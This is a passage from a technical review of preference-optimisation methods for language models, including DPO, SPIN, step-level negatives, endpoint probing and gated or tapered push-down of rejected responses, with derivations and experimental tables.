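$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_+)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y_-\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_-)\big]\Big)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_+)\big].$$

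The second average is zero, by the same identity that removes the baseline from REINFORCE. What remains is supervised training on the chosen responses.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, extend this to later steps, provided that the rejected responses keep coming from the current policy. For small $\beta$, they show that DPO approximately minimises

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_+)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

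The KL term appears because DPO gives extra weight to a pair when its rejected response has become more likely than under the reference policy. With $\beta=0.1$, the coefficient of that term is only 0.05. The derivation replaces DPO's logistic curve with a straight line, so it becomes inaccurate once the implicit rewards in a pair differ by about 2.

Selecting the rejected response for being bad changes the result. If the policy writes two responses and a judge picks the better one, the average gradients of the two add up to zero. Pushing down the worse response then moves the model as far, and in the same direction, on the average first step as raising the better one. Pushing down only wrong answers, as in negative-only training, likewise raises the model's own right answers on average, even if none of them is in the dataset. If the model answers correctly with probability $s$, pushing down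 one wrong answer per pair has on average $s/(1-s)$ times the effect of training on one of its right answers. The two effects are equal when $s$ is one half, and the ratio falls to one-ninth when $s$ is 10%.

### Self-play fine-tuning

The best-known method with random negatives is self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, from Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It starts from a model that has already had supervised training on a dataset of prompts and answers. Each round has three steps:

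1. The current model, $p_t$, writes one response $y'$ to each prompt in the dataset.
2. Training pairs the dataset's answer $y$, as chosen, with the model's response, as rejected.
3. The trained model becomes $p_{t+1}$, which writes the next round's rejected responses and serves as the new reference policy.

The loss is the DPO loss with these pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}),$$

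where $\lambda$ plays the part of DPO's $\beta$. Chen, Deng and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new model learns to tell the dataset's answers from those of its predecessor.

The game ends when the model matches the data. Both responses in a pair then come from the same distribution, so each pair is equally likely in either order. Because $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ is at least $\ell(0)=\log 2$. The current model already has that loss, so further training cannot lower it. If the two distributions differ, some value of $\lambda$ allows an improvement.

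This doesn't prove that training reaches the stopping point. If a round minimises the loss exactly, it ends at

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

If a round reaches the exact minimum of its loss, it multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two responses by $1-1/\lambda$, so with $\lambda=1$ one round reaches the data distribution. With $\lambda=5$ the factor is 0.8 and the error shrinks slowly, but with $\lambda=0.1$ it is $-9$, so the error changes sign and grows ninefold. For example, if the dataset prefers answer A to answer B by 60 to 40 and the model starts at 50 to 50, an exact round with $\lambda=0.1$ ends at about 98 to 2, and the next overshoots even further in the other direction. The experiments used $\lambda=0.1$ in every round but the last, and presumably avoided this only because each round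 stopped well short of the exact minimum.

The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraChat200k. OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues in that dataset, although the paper calls the chosen answers human. Each round used 50,000 prompts and two epochs. From the second round on, the training set also included the previous round's pairs. The table gives scores on a six-benchmark leaderboard and three of its parts.

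| Training | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| One more supervised epoch | 57.23 | 25.85 | 44.39 | 57.89 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4 | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |

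Another epoch of supervised training lowered the average by 0.9 points, while SPIN raised it by 5.0 points using answers from the same dataset. This is good evidence that the rejected responses contributed to the gain. The gain is also puzzling, because the first step of every round is, on average, a supervised step on the chosen answers.

The difference has to arise later in the round. SPIN generates its rejected responses once per round, so after the first update they come from an older policy and their average gradient is no longer zero. The push-down term then pushes the model away from that older policy, as a positive baseline does in off-policy REINFORCE. On this reading, SPIN benefits from slightly stale rejected responses. DPO's pair weights and a different effective step size are other possible causes, and the experiment doesn't separate the three explanations.

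Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs never reached the second round's score, so new responses did help. But the second round also doubled the number of pairs and reset the reference policy. The comparison with DPO changes both the chosen and rejected answers. No run used pairs in which the model wrote both responses, so the experiments don't test mixed pairs against fully on-policy ones.

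### Wrong solutions in mathematics

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, used rejected responses known to be bad. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote and solved new problems resembling those in GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on these solutions, then had the models attempt the same problems. Any attempt with a wrong final answer could become a rejected response.

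DPO on pairs of whole solutions, with a correct one as chosen and a wrong one as rejected, did not improve on supervised training, and tuning $\beta$ didn't fully prevent it from making the model worse. As in GRPO, the loss lowers the probability of the good steps in a wrong solution along with the bad one. It also raises the probability of every step in the correct solution, including steps irrelevant to the answer.

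The remedy was to find the step where the solution went wrong. Let $Q_i$ be the chance that the model can still reach the right answer after step $i$. The credit for that step, called its advantage, is

$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}.$$

Setlur and colleagues estimated $Q_i$ by having the model finish the solution from that point several times. They counted a step as recoverable if any of five continuations would succeed, which reduces the noise in the estimate. If the values after four steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0 and 0, the third step has an advantage of $-0.8$ and is where the model made its mistake. Their method cuts the solution off after that step and uses what remains as the rejected response, so training doesn't lower the probability of the later steps.

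In the ideal version, both responses in the pair share the same text up to the critical step. The shared text cancels out of the DPO margin, so training acts only on the critical step. The practical version pairs the shortened attempt with a separate complete solution, so it can still lower the probability of good steps before the mistake. But this version improved the chance of success at every step, whereas whole-solution DPO improved it only at irrelevant steps.

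The eight-fold figure in the title measures data efficiency. A model trained with these step-level pairs did about as well as supervised training would with eight times as many synthetic problems. The gain in accuracy is smaller than eight-fold because supervised error fell slowly as data increased, in proportion to the number of problems to the power $-0.15$ on GSM8K and $-0.05$ on MATH. At those rates, eight times the data cuts the error by about 27% on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The figure also doesn't count the compute used to generate the extra continuations.

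Training on the model's own correct solutions, without pushing down any responses, also helped, as much as doubling the number of problems. These solutions worked better than the larger models' solutions even with only one per problem. Setlur and colleagues think this is because the model's own text is easier to fit and leads to less memorisation. Their full algorithm also allows these solutions as chosen responses, so the eight-fold gain doesn't come purely from mixed pairs.

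### Changing one side at a time

Pan and colleagues varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. For each prompt, they used a reward model to rank five responses from best to worst, then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on different pairings. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation. Before this training, the model scored 12.7.

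| Chosen | Rejected | Open Assistant 2 prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Best | The current model's own | 19.0 | 37.6 |
| Best | None (supervised training) | 18.7 | 35.8 |

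On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the chosen response moved it by 10.7. Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one at the lowest quality also widens the gap between them, so Pan and colleagues ran a second test to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the gap. Improving the chosen responses at a roughly constant gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

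The last two rows test the theorem, and their scores are close, as it predicts. They also show that replacing the fixed worst response with the model's own current response raised the score by 1.1 points on UltraFeedback and lowered it by 1.9 on Open Assistant. The change lowered seven of the eight scores on the four other benchmarks across both datasets. Random on-policy negatives were therefore no better than a fixed set of poor responses by other writers.

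Another experiment by the same group found more favorable results for on-policy negatives. The researchers selected rejected responses from several of the model's own samples and mixed a few into the fixed data. With the best chosen responses, a 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4, more than the 37.6 from using the model's responses for every pair. With poor chosen responses, the same share raised it only from 25.8 to 27.7. The selection may explain why such a small share had so large an effect, but the experiment did not test randomly picked responses at the same share.

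In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) start from the same Tülu model but reach nearly the opposite conclusion about quality. They paired responses from Qwen models of seven sizes, always treating the larger model's response as chosen. Average performance on 11 benchmarks rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response mattered less once it was about as good as the trained model's own responses. Training the Tülu model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to a 1.5-billion-parameter model's raised its average from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu's standard preference data, which uses responses from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0.

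The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues also found a smaller gain when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the one being trained, and the lower tiers in the Pan experiment may be similarly weak. The measures also differ. AlpacaEval is only one of the 11 benchmarks in the Geng average, and its scores depend strongly on how an answer is written. There is reason to improve the chosen responses first when the goal is better chat answers, but a clear quality gap between two mediocre responses may be enough to improve broader ability.

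Fewer experiments vary the source of each response than its quality. In one, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses paired with those of a related 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9 |
| DPO, own response over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's response over its own | 63.2 |
| Supervised training on its own responses | 62.7 |

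The differences are small, but training on the mixed pair in the third row made the model worse. Using the model's own text as the rejected response doesn't help if the chosen response is even worse.

*WPO* (2024) tested the two sides in another way, by giving more weight to preference pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. Favouring pairs with a likely rejected response worked about as well as favouring pairs in which both responses were likely. Favouring a likely chosen response helped less. This is the best support here for the idea that on-policy negatives do most of the work. But reweighting old responses can't supply mistakes that the dataset lacks. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the weights also correct for off-policy data only if the policy that wrote the data gave every response the same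 probability. (The method still beat DPO consistently in that paper's own runs.)

*3D-Properties* (2024) uses a toy model to test all four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses. On-policy responses start with a probability of 0.12 and off-policy ones with 0.02. Side effects such as the spread of probability to unseen responses were relatively mild when both responses were on-policy, which favours fully on-policy pairs over mixed ones. Because "on-policy" here means only a higher starting probability, the toy model can't show the effect of drawing new samples.

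### How mixed pairs go wrong

When two different writers produce the chosen and rejected responses, every habit that separates them becomes part of the training signal. Pan and colleagues show that DPO's optimum behaves as if the reward were

$$\tilde r(y\mid x)=\log\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses. Quality enters only as far as it affects who would write the response. An opening phrase that the stronger model uses ten times as often earns the same reward as a correct step that it takes ten times as often.

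In one of SPIN's published examples, the starting model answered a question about how people in Southampton commute with precise and probably invented percentages. The dataset's answer began with a disclaimer that it had no access to current data, and spelled "southampton" without a capital. After training, the model's answer opened with the same disclaimer and also dropped the capital. On a similar question about Horsham, the model's answer after three rounds of training disclaimed any recent data but then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a named report, so the model had learned to give the disclaimer without reliably becoming more cautious.

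A contrastive loss can also amplify such a habit far beyond its level in the examples. Geng and colleagues took a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response and trained it on chosen responses with three headings and rejected ones with two. Afterwards it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Supervised training on the chosen responses instead lowered the count from 5.9 to 4.4.

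This failure can look like success during training. SPIN's lowest possible loss is $\log 2$ minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence that measures how easily the two sources can be told apart. A loss that drops quickly towards zero therefore shows that the sources differ, but the difference could be as minor as a greeting that appears in only one of them. Reading samples, or checking whether length and formatting alone separate the pairs, would be more informative.

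One remedy is to make the two responses more alike. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), a stronger model revises the trained model's own response, and the revision is used as the chosen response. The paper finds that this gives much more closely matched pairs than having the stronger model write the chosen response from scratch. Setlur and colleagues' shared opening steps serve the same purpose. For safety training, *More is Less* (2025) compares pairs written entirely by the trained model with pairs in which GPT-4o or larger models write the chosen response and the trained model writes the rejected one. It warns that pairing responses from different models has pitfalls.

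Mixed pairs can also make good responses less likely. SPIN uses every model response as a rejected example, even when it is right. If the model gives a good answer 30% of the time and the dataset gives it 10% of the time, the implied reward is $\log(1/3)$, about $-1.1$, and training makes the answer rarer. In SPIN's results, MMLU stayed below its starting value in every round while most other scores rose, which might be a mild case of this effect. Chen, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how well the method can perform.

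Geng and colleagues saw a more severe version of this problem when the chosen and rejected responses both came from models much stronger than the one in training. Training it to prefer responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions made it worse, and the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses both fell. They suspect that training was making good behaviour less likely. Tracking the chosen response's likelihood would reveal the fall, although a fall is not always harmful. Checking answers before rejecting them, as Setlur and colleagues did, prevents the problem. Where answers can't be checked, one could drop pairs in which a reward model gives the two responses similar scores.

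Finally, the signal fades as the model approaches its target. SPIN's average score rose by 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points in successive rounds. The fading signal explains only part of the last drop, because by then the researchers had also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its initial value and raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 to keep training stable. The training set also kept the previous round's pairs, which preserved some easier contrasts.

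*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) argues that once the chosen response has no advantage over the rejected one, SPIN's loss becomes constant, so any policy is optimal and training becomes unstable. It proposes training on triplets instead. The argument holds exactly for a linear loss or for identical responses. If the responses differ but come from the same distribution, the current model still minimises SPIN's average logistic loss, and moving away from it raises that loss. But real datasets are finite, so the model can keep lowering its training loss by memorising which response came from which source. That would also cause instability, and the training loss would fall below $\log 2$ while the loss on held-out pairs stayed at or above it.

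Setlur and colleagues found a related limit in a toy path-finding task. Step-level training helped a model whose supervised training was stopped early, but added nothing for one that had memorised its training data. The second model no longer failed at the critical step, so it made no informative mistakes to train on.

### How much of the on-policy gain they recover

Random on-policy negatives don't recover the gain on their own. When they are freshly sampled from the current model, their average effect on the first training step is zero. In the experiment closest to that condition, they barely improved on supervised training with the same chosen responses. SPIN did much better than supervised training, but its negatives were fixed within each round, and further supervised training on its chosen answers no longer helped.

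Negatives selected for being bad recover more of the on-policy gain. They provide information about which of the model's own responses are better, and Setlur and colleagues gained more from training with them than from training on the model's correct solutions alone. The share of the gain they recover is unknown, because none of these experiments compares the preference reward from mixed and fully on-policy pairs using the same judge and number of samples.

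Mixed pairs, in which only the rejected response is the model's own, probably capture only part of the on-policy gain. Tang and colleagues' best-of-2 runs suggest that some of that gain comes from fresh chosen responses, which mixed pairs lack. A mixed design can still produce the better model if a much stronger writer supplies the chosen responses, but that advantage comes from the writer's strength.

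## Likelihoods during training and the effect of changing the push-down term

Most of the experiments so far compared finished models. Measurements during training can show how the push-down term changes the model, and making the term weaker or stronger tests whether the final result depends on it.

### How the two likelihoods move

Tajwar and colleagues tracked the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses in held-out preference pairs. DPO steadily widened the margin between them, while with supervised training on the chosen responses it settled near zero. The individual likelihoods moved differently in the two settings with real preference data.

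| Training | Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm | Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Both fall, the rejected response further | Chosen rises, rejected falls |
| Supervised | Both rise | Both rise |

Supervised training made the rejected responses more likely even though they were not in its training data, presumably because two answers to the same prompt have a lot in common. Tajwar and colleagues' explanation of the DPO results also depends on this overlap. In their account, DPO can raise the likelihood of the preferred response while lowering that of the rejected one if the two differ enough and the model is large enough. The two responses in an AlpacaFarm pair come from the same small model, while an UltraFeedback pair may contain one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5.

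In the bandit problem, IPO raised the likelihood of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones when there were few prompts, but with many prompts both likelihoods could fall. The lost probability went to responses outside the pairs, which could be good or bad.

The AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback runs differ in model, starting point and data, so they can't show which of these matters most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) ran DPO with several models on the same data. On UltraFeedback, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 7.33 for Pythia-410M and rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B, so the model matters even on the same data. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because on Anthropic-HH the log-likelihood of the chosen responses fell by 6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B and by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B.

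The starting point can make a fall unavoidable. If the reference policy already matches the distribution of chosen responses exactly, the average change in their log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is never positive. Any change to the model then makes the chosen responses less likely on average, however good the change is. Tajwar and colleagues credit this point to Rafailov and colleagues, and add that the likelihood often falls even when the condition doesn't hold.

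A drop in the likelihood of the chosen responses does not reliably indicate that training has failed. DPO achieved higher gold reward than supervised training on both datasets, including AlpacaFarm, where it made the chosen responses less likely.

### Measuring each half of the update

A likelihood curve shows the combined effect of raising chosen responses and lowering rejected ones. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues developed endpoint probing. They take the finished model's answers, called endpoints, to a set of held-out prompts. At each checkpoint saved earlier in the run, they test whether a training step would make those answers more likely.

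Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the endpoints, and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. For a small step, the fall in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is approximately the learning rate times

$$\delta(\mathcal{L})=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}.$$

A positive score means that the step moves the model towards its final answers, and a negative score means that it moves the model away. Because gradients add, the score of the whole loss is the sum of the scores of its parts:

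$$\delta(\mathcal{L})=\delta(\mathcal{L}^+)+\delta(\mathcal{L}^-).$$

For DPO, $\mathcal{L}^+$ raises the likelihood of the chosen response and $\mathcal{L}^-$ lowers that of the rejected response. For PPO and GRPO, $\mathcal{L}^+$ covers samples with positive advantages and $\mathcal{L}^-$ covers those with negative advantages. Wang and colleagues checked the approximation by taking gradient steps on copies of the model, and the scores tracked the actual changes almost perfectly.

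In the earlier four-response example, pushing down the fourth and least likely response scores $+0.15$ if the model ends up giving the first response and $-0.15$ if it ends up giving the second. The score for the same push-down step therefore depends on where training finishes.

The results below are for endpoints on new prompts. For both kinds of DPO and for PPO, the prompts also came from a different dataset than the training prompts.

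| Method | Training responses | Raising term | Push-down term | Whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, which only pushes down | Fixed | None | Towards endpoints | Towards |
| Offline DPO | Fixed | Towards, then away | Away, then towards | Towards |
| Online DPO | Fresh | Towards, then away | Away, then towards | Weakly towards |
| PPO | Fresh | Towards | Away | Slightly away |
| GRPO | Fresh | Towards | Away | Near zero, either sign |
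| On-policy distillation | Fresh | Towards, then away | Towards | Towards |

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to forget given responses, using the same fading loss as NOPO. Its positive scores are unsurprising, because their sum over a run approximates the total rise in the likelihood of the final answers, and a trained model normally gives its own final answers a higher likelihood than the starting model did. When push-down is the only term, that rise has to come from it. On the larger of the two Llama models tested, the alignment between the two gradients faded towards zero as training went on.

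PPO's scores were slightly negative at the checkpoints, so the same sum predicts that its final answers became no likelier during training. If they did become likelier, something outside the measured gradient was responsible, possibly the KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues left out of the analysis, or the optimiser, which rescales each gradient before applying it.

### Online DPO resembles offline DPO

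Offline and online DPO share a loss, so they are the most relevant comparison for the loss-based explanation. The online run trained Qwen3-1.7B for 240 updates. Before each update, the current model wrote two responses to each of 128 prompts, and a reward model ranked them. The push-down term pointed away from the endpoints early on and towards them by step 120, while the raising term had turned away from them by step 150. In offline DPO on the same model, the reversal happened between steps 120 and 150.

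Wang and colleagues conclude that whether the data are on-policy doesn't by itself determine the role of each term. The other results support this, since PPO, online DPO and on-policy distillation all train on the model's own text but each shows a different pattern. On-policy sampling evidently doesn't give the push-down term a single effect that could explain on-policy gains in general.

The online result is limited evidence because it comes from a single run, and that run does not show the on-policy advantage that needs explaining. It reached a win rate of 62.1% against the supervised starting model, while offline DPO on the same model reached 72.1%, though with different data and a learning rate 100 times as high.

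The measurement also used 500 pairs recorded over the whole run rather than fresh pairs at each checkpoint. If all fresh pairs have equal weight, raising the better response and lowering the worse one have the same average effect, so the two terms should have equal scores. With the recorded pairs, the two terms had opposite scores at most checkpoints.

The age of the pairs could explain both the opposite signs and the reversal. Early in the run, most of the recorded pairs come from later versions of the policy, so raising the likelihood of either response moves the model towards its later state. Late in the run, most come from earlier versions, so raising their likelihood moves the model back towards its earlier state. The reversal would then fall near the middle of the run, as it did. But offline DPO also reversed, even though its pairs never changed, so there may be another cause. Recomputing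 the scores with pairs sampled at each checkpoint would show whether the age of the pairs is responsible.

By the baseline identity, the two terms in PPO and GRPO should also agree on average for any one prompt, provided rewards are right-or-wrong and samples are exactly on-policy. But Wang and colleagues found that the two terms opposed each other throughout, and they suggest that push-down keeps the model exploring alternatives.

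The sampling settings may offer a simpler explanation. The PPO runs excluded the least likely tokens, and the Qwen run also used a temperature of 0.7, so the training text was more predictable than the policy itself. Raising the probability of such text, good or bad, tends to make the model more predictable, and lowering it tends to do the reverse. The endpoints were produced by greedy decoding, so they were the model's most predictable answers. The raising term would therefore point towards them and the push-down term away from them even if the rewards were random. This can't be the whole cause, because two of the three GRPO tasks sampled at temperature 1 and showed the same opposition. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the pattern depends on response quality.

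### A negative score does not mean harm

The endpoints of training are not necessarily the best places to stop, so a term that moves the model away from them might be interfering with learning, or it might be keeping the other term from going too far. Wang and colleagues tested this on offline DPO by removing each term during the phase when its score was negative.

One test trained the models without the push-down term from the start, through step 3,000 for Pythia-2.8B and step 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. The other started from ordinary DPO checkpoints later in training (step 6,000 and step 180, respectively) and continued with the push-down term alone. Both changes lowered win rates against the supervised starting model. The push-down term was therefore useful early in training, even though it opposed the endpoints, and the raising term was useful late in training.

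This is direct evidence that push-down helps offline DPO, since only the terms of the loss changed. It is weaker evidence that the two terms regulate each other, because neither test rescaled the remaining term, so the size of the update changed as well as its direction. Continuing with push-down alone would be risky at any stage, since nothing would then keep the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling. No run removed a term while its score was positive, so we can't tell whether the sign of the score predicts how harmful it is to remove the term.

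### Scheduling the push-down term

The same paper turns the reversal into a training method. Controlled DPO, or cDPO, minimises

$$2(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{L}^+_{\text{DPO}}+2\lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $\lambda_t$ rises from 0 to 1 over a chosen stretch of training. At $\lambda_t=0$ the model trains only on chosen responses, at one half it gets ordinary DPO, and at 1 it gets only push-down. For Qwen3-1.7B, the change ran from step 100 to step 200.

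GPT-5.5 judged the resulting models on AlpacaEval against their supervised starting points. Ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons for Qwen3-1.7B, while the alternative cDPO schedules that Wang and colleagues tried won between 83.6% and 87.9%. For Llama3-8B, DPO won 67.1% and the alternative schedules won between 69.5% and 77.5%. Every alternative schedule beat DPO on both models, so the gains don't depend on one lucky choice. But the win rates aren't corrected for length, so longer answers may account for some of the improvement.

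The gains are also hard to reconcile with the removal tests. The Pythia schedule used no push-down until step 2,500 and only push-down after step 6,500, which nearly combines the two changes that had each lowered win rates. Perhaps the doubled weights or the gradual handover explain the gains, or perhaps the early loss helps later in the run. Whatever the reason, the timing of push-down matters here even though the data stay fixed.

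For PPO and GRPO, the schedules multiply only the push-down term by a factor $\lambda_t$, where $\lambda_t = 1$ gives the standard method. The best settings on validation data vary too much to suggest a general rule.

| Run | Change to the push-down term |
|---|---|
| PPO, Pythia-2.8B | 8% weaker at one step in four |
| PPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 1% weaker for about half of the steps |
| PPO, Llama3-8B | 59% to 95% weaker at four steps in ten |
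| GRPO, function calling | At most 0.1% weaker, at four steps in ten |
| GRPO, retail customer service | Up to 80% stronger as more prompts are fully solved |
| GRPO, mathematics | 10% weaker throughout |

The controlled version had the higher average score over three training runs in all of these settings. But the function-calling run changed the push-down term by only 0.1%, far less than the ordinary variation between batches, so a gain there is more likely to reflect chance or the choice of checkpoint than better control of push-down. The Llama and retail runs changed the term substantially but in opposite directions, so together they give no consistent evidence that on-policy training benefits from either more push-down or less.

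### Gating unlikely rejected responses

A schedule treats all pairs alike at a given step. The squeezing effect, by contrast, is worst for rejected responses that are already unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi therefore weaken push-down separately for each pair, according to how likely the current model finds the rejected response. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate:

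$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r_\theta^+-g\,r_\theta^-\big]\Big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(\alpha(s-\tau)\big).$$

Here $r_\theta^+$ and $r_\theta^-$ are the log-ratios of the policy to the reference policy for the two responses, and $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. With the chosen settings, $\alpha=50$ and $\tau=0.10$, the gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.20, 0.50 when $s$ is 0.10, and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. A second version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities to detect a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise ordinary response. This version uses $\tau=0.005$, so its gate never falls below 0.44.

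The gate weakens push-down, but it also shrinks the margin in the loss, so DPO's weight on the pair stays high for longer. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response's log-probability hasn't changed, and the rejected response's has fallen by 20. Ordinary DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.12. With a gate of 0.1, the weight is 0.45, which makes the push on the chosen response almost four times as strong and cuts the push on the rejected one by more than half. Gate-DPO therefore tests the combined effect of less push-down and more positive training.

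The table shows changes in log-likelihood for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH, relative to the supervised starting model. The extended stage is Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which adds the rejected responses to supervised training before DPO.

| Training | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after an extended supervised stage | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
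| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Gating reduced the margin somewhat but prevented nearly all of the unintended loss of likelihood. Gating and IPO both reached a margin of 8.48, but IPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses and reduced that of unrelated responses by more than five times as much. The margin is therefore a poor guide to what happened to the rest of the distribution. The extended supervised stage somewhat reduced the loss of likelihood on unrelated responses but not on the chosen ones.

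Gating made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. It is much less certain whether this makes the answers better. On 30 held-out prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates between 52.0% and 68.7%. With one judgement per prompt, a win rate over 30 prompts has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The comparisons also reuse the same prompts, so the 32 results are not independent. All training was offline.

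### Tapering old failures

Reusing old data can create this problem even if the model generated every response itself. Each time training pushes down a saved failure, the current policy becomes less likely to produce it, but the next push isn't necessarily weaker. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback loop and the conditions under which push-down remains useful.

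In the simplest case, the policy is a bell curve over a single number. Let $m_+$ be the average of the good examples, $m_-$ the average of the bad ones, and $\rho$ the total weight on bad examples divided by the total weight on good ones. If $\rho<1$, training settles at

$$m^*=m_++\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+-m_-).$$

If the good examples average 10 and the bad ones average 6, positive-only training settles at 10. Adding push-down with $\rho=0.5$ moves the policy to 14, and $\rho=0.8$ moves it to 26. At $\rho=1$ the policy never stops drifting, and above 1 it has no stable resting point. If the best answer is 12, $\rho=1/3$ reaches it, and any $\rho$ above 0.5 does worse than no push-down. The same kind of extrapolation helped DPO in the Min Length task, but that task didn't include the risk of overshooting.

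To limit the risk, their method, DRPO, keeps nearby failures at full strength and tapers distant ones. For language models it measures distance by average surprisal per token, which is the negative logarithm of the quantity that Gate-DPO uses. If $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of a failure's token probabilities, its weight is

$$\min\Big\{1,\Big(\frac{\bar p}{p_0}\Big)^{k}\Big\},$$

where $p_0$ is the threshold and $k$ sets how fast the weight falls beyond it. With $k=1$, a failure ten times less likely than the threshold gets a tenth of the push.

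Huo and colleagues used a small simulated task with a bell-curve policy to test whether distant failures cause the damage. Removing or capping distant failures prevented the collapse in performance, as did weakening all push-down equally. Removing nearby failures left the collapse largely unchanged. As push-down grew from zero, reward first rose above the level reached by training on good examples alone, then fell. The task's design partly explains the rise, because the best action lay beyond the good examples, on the side away from the nearby failures.

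They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on a fixed set of correct solutions and wrong attempts for Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. In a development sweep with two runs per setting, the share of puzzles solved within eight attempts was at best 14.0% for positive-only training, 14.2% with uniformly weakened push-down, and 15.7% with DRPO. The taper improved on uniform weakening by about one and a half points. In the main comparison, DPO solved 8.5%, but it had a separate supervised stage beforehand, and a third of its answers weren't valid expressions. On nine simulated robot tasks, DRPO effectively tied the best earlier method listed, with a total score of 698.8 against 698.5.

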